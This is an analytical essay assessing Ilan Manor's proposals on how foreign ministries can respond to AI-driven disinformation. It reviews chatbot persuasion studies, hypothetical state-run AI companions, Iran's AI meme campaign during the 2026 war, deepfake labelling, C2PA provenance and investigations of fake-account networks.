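In *CompanionSim* (2026), companion-like behaviour did not raise raters' trust in chatbots, and women trusted the companion-like ones less. Claims by the chatbot about its relationship with the user were particularly damaging to trust. However, the raters had no attachment to the chatbots they judged, whereas Manor is concerned with people who have confided in one for months.

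There is now little doubt that chatbots can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, mostly on British policy questions, with 6,923 people. Participants typed to either a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, without being told which. The AI models moved opinion about 14 points on a 100-point scale relative to a chat on a neutral subject. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3 points, and 9.7 after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

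The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

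This only partly supports Manor's theory. Persuasion that doesn't depend on accuracy would suit a propagandist. But Manor expects companions to persuade through emotional support, whereas these models persuaded by presenting many facts and supposed facts. A gentle remark about NATO in a companion's conversation about grief would lack most of what made these models effective.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants in the policy experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A companion could try to persuade its user every day, but nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers,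 suggests that the main obstacle to changing behaviour may be getting people to engage at all. People already engage with companion apps, which is the best argument for taking Manor's warning seriously.

State-run AI companions remain conjecture. Manor gives two hypothetical examples, a Russian app that presents the war in Ukraine as defence against NATO and a Chinese one that introduces "diverse" views on Taiwan. He writes in the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *AI Companions* that the use of companions for disinformation "has yet to take form". The closest real practice that Hackenburg and colleagues mention is the reported use of AI in covert influence operations to hold text conversations with members of the public, which does not require a lasting relationship.

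A state that launched its own app might also struggle to find users. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their survey participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Manor's main example, Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform. At that price, a state might find it easier to buy an established companion platform than to build one.

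Manor calls an AI companion and its user a "hermetically sealed ecosystem" that warnings and corrections cannot enter. But users also read the news and talk to other people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warnings reduced the persuasive effect of AI conversations by about two points on average. It is still unclear whether a warning would work on someone attached to the chatbot.

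### Pictures that nobody takes for real

After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, an AI-generated image showed Donald Trump sitting in front of Maduro, who was frozen in carbon. The image alludes to *Star Wars*, in which the gangster Jabba the Hutt displays the frozen smuggler Han Solo as a trophy. In the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Public Diplomacy in an Age of Synthetic Intertextuality*, Manor uses it to explain synthetic intertextuality, his term for AI-made images that take their meaning from films, posters and other familiar images. Borrowing from familiar images in this way used to require artistic skill, but people can now do it with just a prompt.

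Manor expects four effects:

- **Simplified crises.** People come to understand wars through films, and expect the quick victories that heroes win.
- **Emotional appeal.** Images spread because recognising a favourite film is a pleasure, while people who miss the reference drop out of the debate.
- **Attractive villains.** A "Darth Putin" may inherit some of the awe that audiences feel for Darth Vader.
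- **Polarisation.** Groups that picture each other as orcs lose the middle ground where public diplomacy takes place.

He supports these claims with examples but no audience research. His own reading of the Maduro picture suggests that the effects may be less predictable than he thinks. He finds three meanings in it: Maduro is Trump's new decoration, Trump is a gangster who broke international law, or Trump has terrible taste. Trump's supporters and opponents could therefore both enjoy it.

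An obvious fake can still pose a problem for diplomats. In February 2025 Trump shared an AI-generated video of himself and Benjamin Netanyahu at a "Trump Gaza" resort. Strachan and Manor ask whether it was a ghoulish joke or a signal of a long-term plan, and whether a ministry loses credibility by answering something so absurd or must restate its position anyway. They count the video among AI's "competing realities", but viewers already knew that the resort did not exist. Governments could not tell what Trump intended, which is an old problem in diplomacy and one that fact-checking cannot solve. A ministry could restate its policy on Gaza without discussing the video, though silence about the video might look like acceptance.

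### Iran's Lego videos and joking embassies

The 2026 war tested Manor's idea on a much larger scale. Explosive Media, a Tehran outlet, had been making Farsi videos with human presenters that drew few viewers. On 7 March it switched to English-language AI videos with Lego-style figures that mocked Trump. RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, from a Canadian government unit that tracks foreign disinformation, estimates that at least 83 million users saw them that month. It also gives 83 million as the number of views, although one person can watch several videos. The outlet had called itself independent, but EBU's *'Slopaganda'* reports that one of its creators told the BBC that the Iranian regime was a "customer".

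Iranian embassies took up the same style. In *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Sikora and Bodnar (2026) followed about 150 diplomatic and official accounts on X from 50 days before the war began to 50 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,500 | 40,000 |
| Views | 55 million | 896 million |
| Likes | 660,000 | 22 million |

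Much of the increase came from posting more, but views per post also rose about fourfold, from roughly 5,200 to 22,400. The most viewed post, from the embassy in Tajikistan, was an AI video of Jesus knocking Trump into a pit of fire, with 24.1 million views. Posts without AI could also draw millions of views. When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the embassy in Zimbabwe posted a text reply, "We've lost the keys", which drew 6.9 million views.

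ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran’s Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) counted 597 million views for a narrower group of 98 embassies and consulates between 28 February and 10 May. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) reported more than a billion views for two networks of pro-Iranian accounts in the war's first month. RRM Canada attributes those billion views to Iran's own operations, although ISD found no firm evidence that a state backed either network.

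The material looks much as Manor predicted. It was funny and turned the war into a story of good and evil. Moustafa Ayad of ISD describes something like Manor's attractive villains in ISD's *Iran takes new approach to war propaganda*, saying that the anti-American message came from Lego versions of Iran's leaders "who look like fun".

### Whether views mean persuasion

Sikora and Bodnar go further and conclude that the accounts changed how people saw Iran, from a repressive theocracy to a witty underdog. They infer this from engagement and cite no opinion data. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and a like may come from someone who already agreed. The war would also have drawn attention to Iranian embassies whatever they posted. Sikora and Bodnar say the war cannot explain the whole increase, but they don't compare these embassies with any that kept to formal language.

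American polls offer a rough check. Before the war, YouGov's *Few Americans support USA military action against Iran* (2026) found 49 percent opposed to attacking Iran and 27 percent in favour, so the videos already had a large sympathetic audience. In late March, *Gas Prices Are Americans' Top Concern in Iran War* (Poushter, Schulman and Prozorovsky, 2026) found that 69 percent thought Iran was not doing enough to avoid civilian casualties, while 45 percent thought the same of the United States. A month of popular videos had evidently not made Iran look humane to most Americans. However, the survey did not measure change, and it preceded the embassies' biggest successes in April.

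The Iranian journalist Mahsa Aminolahi told EBU that the message was the one she had grown up with, in new packaging, and that it appealed to people whose anti-imperialist views it confirmed. In Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes*, Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council stresses instead that familiar imagery can reach people who would otherwise ignore the war. Both may be right. The second group matters more for persuasion, but view counts do not distinguish between the two.

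Iran gained an audience that it can address again. Its embassy in South Africa went from about 4,000 followers to more than 150,000 in 50 days. But this popularity did not protect Iran's diplomats from ordinary consequences. ASL19 reports that on 28 April, Britain summoned the Iranian ambassador over a Telegram post that called for people to register support for the Islamic Republic and allegedly encouraged violence among Iranians in the UK.

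## What foreign ministries can do

Foreign ministries usually answer disinformation by debunking it (correcting a false claim after it spreads) or prebunking it (warning people about the claim or its techniques beforehand). In February 2024 Manor asked what ministries could do in a post-reality world, where debunking and visual proof "will no longer be effective". In his essays he argues for, but does not test, several responses: alliances with celebrities, an international promise not to forge, regulation of technology companies, defences against hostile AI companions, and more experimenting by diplomats.

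### Corrections and warnings

Manor seems to have given up on debunking too soon. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, a specific warning nearly halved the share of viewers who relied on the deepfake. However, the warning came before the video, while a ministry's correction usually comes after people have seen the fake.

Ministries also try to discredit whoever is making a false claim, but this may add little when the speaker is a deepfake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes a test with a fake video of a witness accusing someone of a crime. Giving people further reasons to doubt the witness did not make a warning that the video was fake more effective.

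Prebunking does not require anyone to have checked the claim first. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the persuasion strategies used in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. About 65 percent appealed to authority, and a similar share appealed to emotion. The researchers then taught these strategies to some of 749 American adults, and reminded some of those they taught that using a persuasive technique does not make a claim false. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how believable they found 20 written claims, 13 of which were false and AI-generated.

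The main measure was the gap between people's average ratings of true and false claims. The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics and hardly at all for familiar ones. People who had the briefing believed true claims as much as everyone else did, so the briefing avoided the slight loss of trust that followed the German newspaper's picture quiz.

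The result for unfamiliar claims is encouraging for public diplomacy, since most people know little about a border clash between two distant countries. People in those two countries know and care much more, so a briefing would probably help them less. Guo and colleagues also tested only short texts without pictures, so their experiment does not show whether the lesson would protect people against a convincing video.

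### Trusted public figures

Manor wants ministries to form long-term coalitions with people audiences already trust, such as journalists, academics and celebrities. His model is Ukraine, whose digital ambassadors include the actor Mark Hamill, the singer Barbra Streisand and the Yale historian Timothy Snyder. They attract very different followers. In a crisis, a ministry could give them all the same account of events to pass on to people who never read ministry posts.

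Ukraine's experience shows that celebrities will use their reach to help a government. But much of their work has been raising money through United24, the government's fundraising platform, which is easier than what Manor has in mind. People who donate because Hamill asks probably sympathise with Ukraine already. To convince someone who doubts a video, he would have to give them a reason to think he knows whether it is real, and he will usually have only Ukraine's word for it. Snyder can speak with authority on Russia's historical claims about Ukraine, but he is no better placed than Hamill to judge a new satellite image.

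Manor cites no research on whether trust in a celebrity carries over to a disputed fact. In the Sudanese replies on X, people seemed to judge the speaker more than the recording, which suggests that it sometimes might, but that a celebrity would mostly convince existing admirers. Journalists can better check facts, but people trust them partly for their independence, which a standing arrangement with a foreign ministry would put at risk.

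Opponents can attack the ambassadors too. The European Parliament briefing *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025) describes a fake E! News video claiming that the US aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. The video came from a Russia-aligned campaign that impersonated more than 80 organisations in early 2025. American political figures spread such videos as evidence that USAID had misused its money.

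Forgers can also imitate people whom the audience already trusts. In August 2025 a network of fake accounts promoted an AI-made music video of Mehdi Yarrahi, Toomaj Salehi and Shervin Hajipour, three Iranian singers whom the authorities had imprisoned for supporting the 2022–23 protests. The video changed the words of Hajipour's protest song "Baraye" into a call for revolution. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had only 466 views on YouTube two months later, and that Salehi's neck tattoo was visible in some shots but not others. The fake was poor, but a better one would have used the singers' credibility without their consent.

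### A promise not to forge

In the post-reality essay on BIDD, Manor proposes that states agree not to use AI to spread "false yet believable realities". He admits that this "seems farfetched", because Russia and the United States would both have to join, as would North and South Korea. But he thinks it may be possible because post-reality threatens every state's diplomacy.

The network that faked the singers is a good test of this idea. Fittarelli and colleagues, most of them at the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, found more than 50 fake X accounts urging Iranians to overthrow their government. On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison between about 11:17 and 12:18. At 12:05, during the strikes, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance. International news outlets republished it before BBC Persian identified it as fake. From 12:36,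 the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners. Most of these posts had very few views, and the appeal failed.

The timing suggests that whoever ran the accounts knew about the attack in advance. Fittarelli and colleagues conclude that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely responsible. They could not prove it, and they did not rule out American involvement. Citizen Lab has since called the campaign "Israeli-backed" without repeating these reservations. An agreement between states would have to deal with many cases like this one, in which the evidence points to a government but the government can still deny involvement.

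It would also need a better definition of what it forbids. Israel really did bomb the prison, so a government could argue that the forged video did not spread a false reality. But the video did harm of the kind that worries Manor, because it gave people a reason to distrust genuine footage of the strike.

Manor's reason for optimism is also weak. A government that publishes a successful forgery gets all the military or political benefit, while every government shares the damage to public trust. Each therefore has a reason to publish forgeries, even if all would be better off without them. If Citizen Lab is right about Israel's role in the Evin video, the shared danger did little to deter Israel. Israel was exposed to that danger too, and nine months after the video Netanyahu was struggling to convince people that he was alive.

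It might be more realistic for governments to make a narrower promise that their ministries, embassies and leaders will not present AI-made images as real, and will correct any that they share by mistake. This would not stop covert campaigns, but breaches would be easy to attribute because everyone can see who runs an official account. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the Evin video. It is unclear whether he knew it was fake, but under such a rule he would at least have had to take it down.

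### Sources, labels and signed files

Manor wants social media and AI to be regulated. In his essay on real fakes for BIDD, he writes that regulating social media platforms must be the top priority for diplomats who believe in multilateralism. He proposed in 2023, writing for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, that ChatGPT cite its sources for each answer, recommend further reading and warn users when an answer might be biased or wrong.

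Companies have partly met the first of these requests. Many chatbots now search the web and link to the pages they use, so a reader can check whether a quoted source exists. But links do not show how a model's training shaped the rest of its answer, and the linked page may be propaganda. Bentzen warns that states can deliberately pollute the material that companies train their models on.

Warnings about bias are harder because somebody has to decide what counts as biased, and it probably shouldn't be foreign ministries. A ministry with influence over the warnings would be tempted to attach them to accurate answers it disliked, as China's might with ChatGPT's answer about human rights.

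The European Union's AI Act covers part of what Manor wants. It requires companies that offer AI generators to mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect. Organisations and professionals that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for obvious satire and art. Chatbots must make clear to users that they are not human. The Act, adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government might well describe a covert influence campaign as serving one of those purposes.

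Labels may also do less than legislators hope. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made people judge a text less accurate but did not significantly change their support for the policy it described.

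These experiments tested arguments, though, and an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A label should matter more for a picture of an explosion, which is persuasive mainly because people think a camera recorded it. Clark and Lewandowsky's results are a better guide here. They suggest that a clear label would help a good deal, but that many viewers would still be influenced.

Provenance marking identifies genuine files instead of fake ones. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed, and anyone who tampers with the file breaks the signature. Camera makers such as Leica, Sony and Nikon, and AI companies such as OpenAI and Google, support a shared standard called C2PA. Most pictures online still have no such record, partly because platforms often remove it on upload, so a missing record does not prove that a picture is fake.

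Signing its own files would help a ministry most against impersonation. The network that Citizen Lab studied circulated a fake BBC Persian article and two fake BBC Persian news videos, and a reader used to signed BBC material could have noticed the missing signature. Signing would help much less when people distrust the signer, as Netanyahu's doubters did.

### Defences against hostile companions

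In his essay on AI companions for E-International Relations, Manor sets governments four aims: prevention, detection, response and resilience. They would prevent attacks by vetting companion apps, testing those that promise emotional support, and asking technology companies to remove malicious ones from app stores. They would detect attacks by letting users report suspicious behaviour and by analysing data for anomalies, such as a sudden change in mood across all of an app's companions. They would respond by exposing the state behind the app, and build resilience by teaching heavy users how AI works.

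Detection raises the most serious objection, because a government can hardly measure the mood of people's conversations with AI companions unless someone analyses them, and people tell companions about their depression and their marriages. Even if the company did the analysis and passed on only totals, users would have to trust both the company and the state. The method might also work poorly, since an ordinary software update can change the tone of every companion overnight, and an app that had favoured a government since its launch would show no sudden change.

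Regulators could check an app for propaganda without reading anyone's conversations by opening test accounts and asking the same political questions every week. This would catch an app that gave everybody the same propaganda, but it would be less likely to catch one that waited months for a user to confide a weakness. Manor worries most about the second case, so some test accounts would need long, believable histories.

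Screening who owns the apps would be even less intrusive, and governments already know how to do it. In 2019 the US government made the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr agree to sell it, reportedly out of concern for users' personal data. The same power could stop a hostile state from buying an established companion platform, though it would not reveal a hidden change to a model that the platform rents from someone else.

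Manor acknowledges that, for his plan to work, users would have to trust the authorities as much as they trust their companions, "yet few citizens have intimate relation with regulatory bodies or state agencies". He proposes publishing detailed examples of how a state has manipulated an app. This seems sensible, particularly if independent researchers can check the evidence, since a user who distrusts the government may still believe a university. Foreign ministries would have only a small part in most of this work, which is better suited to consumer, health and security agencies.

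### Diplomats' own use of AI

Manor makes three recommendations in his essay on real fakes, and he thinks the most important is that diplomats try the technologies themselves. Many have now begun doing so. Kruchoski (2026), a former State Department official, writes in The Foreign Service Journal that American diplomats are using tools the department already has to build AI into their work. The Foreign Service Journal's *Beyond Borders* (2026) reports that Estonia's foreign ministry uses AI for tasks including real-time translation.

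Manor (2025), in *Leveraging AI in Public Diplomacy*, reports mixed results from using AI in diplomacy. One diplomat said of an AI-written speech to the UN Human Rights Council that "no one would remember this address five minutes after it was given". Manor also doubts that an in-house tool trained on past crises would help much in a new one, because crises can differ. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, for example, did not resemble its stealthy seizure of Crimea.

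Manor is more hopeful about using chatbots to gauge world opinion. He suggests that a ministry could ask ChatGPT for ten good and ten bad things about its country and treat the answers as a summary of common beliefs. He concedes that chatbots learn mostly from English-language material. But five months later he was also describing them as extensions of state power, and if he is right, their answers are a poor measure of what the world thinks. A ministry would do better to run a survey, and use chatbots to find out what they tell people about its country.

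Sevin and Eken (2024), in *Yet another turn*, question starting with the technology. Sweden opened an embassy in the virtual world Second Life and several countries followed, but none of these embassies was still open when they wrote. Although they expect AI to matter far more than Second Life did, they would rather ask first what diplomacy lacks and then whether AI can supply it. They think diplomacy mainly lacks trust, which people build slowly by dealing with one another. Their criticism is fair when applied to experimenting for its own sake, but a diplomat who has made a deepfake probably understands the danger better than one who has only read about it.

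In 2023, Manor predicted on BIDD that the volume of falsehoods might force ministries to build chatbots that would reply automatically, leaving diplomats to watch AI systems fight one another. Two years later, his emphasis had changed. Strachan and Manor warned that a ministry that used AI to tailor its replies to each audience would be "surrendering to a fractured reality".

The two essays are compatible, because a chatbot can reply quickly without giving each group a different account. Diplomats have always adapted their language and examples to their listeners. The danger begins when they also change the facts or the policy they present, and a ministry could guard against this by publishing all the versions side by side.

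Accuracy is a bigger obstacle to automatic replies. Guo and colleagues also gave their briefing to language models role-playing American adults. The complete briefing made GPT-4o-mini much better at telling true claims from false ones, widening the gap between its ratings of them from 0.77 to 2.06 points. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the persuasion strategies without the reminder that persuasion does not prove falsehood, its gap on unfamiliar claims shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 points because it rated true ones lower. Both models are now old, but a ministry whose chatbot publicly denounced a true report would help its opponents, so it makes sense to let software draft replies and have a person approve them.

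### Exposing the people behind the fakes

Governments often investigate the accounts that spread disinformation, an approach Manor's proposals largely omit. In France, an agency under the prime minister called VIGINUM looks for foreign interference online. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) cites the June 2025 report that VIGINUM produced with the British Foreign Office and the EU's diplomatic service on African Initiative, a Russian media outlet. The EU service also publishes regular threat reports and a public collection of debunked Russian claims.

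Foreign ministries can detect a disinformation network without proving that each picture is false. Researchers at Clemson University first noticed the network behind the Evin video because 37 accounts posted at the same hours, through the same version of X, with stolen profile pictures and identical strings of hashtags. These patterns would have been visible even if the network had used a better video generator.

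Fredheim and Pamment (2025) argue in *Assessing the risks and opportunities posed by AI-enhanced influence operations* that AI can supply content but does not hide the behaviour of fake accounts, and that the immediate threat comes from people working with AI. They recall that the US embassy in Moscow once mocked a forged letter by correcting its English. A troll farm can use a chatbot to fix such errors, so it can hire staff for their loyalty regardless of their language skills.

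Later cases mostly fit this description. The Evin network posted during something close to office hours and made at least three-quarters of its posts from desktop computers. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* mentions a commercial service, exposed by Anthropic in April 2025, that used AI and fake personas to promote its clients' political messages. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* concludes that AI has made campaigns faster and larger while their quality remains low. However, Fredheim and Pamment were writing about the models of 2023, which often exposed an operation by posting a stock refusal. Current models do this less often and need less supervision, so the human role in such operations may shrink.

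Investigations are slow. Citizen Lab published its findings almost four months after the Evin strike, long after the war had ended. A ministry therefore still needs to issue corrections quickly during a crisis, but it can use what investigators learn to recognise the same network next time.

Such units are also politically vulnerable. In April 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, accusing it of helping to censor Americans. Any ministry that follows Manor's advice to "promote a single reality" can expect a similar accusation, because its opponents will ask who gave it the right to choose that reality. It can answer more easily if it publishes the posting times, account records and original files, so that people who distrust the government can check them.
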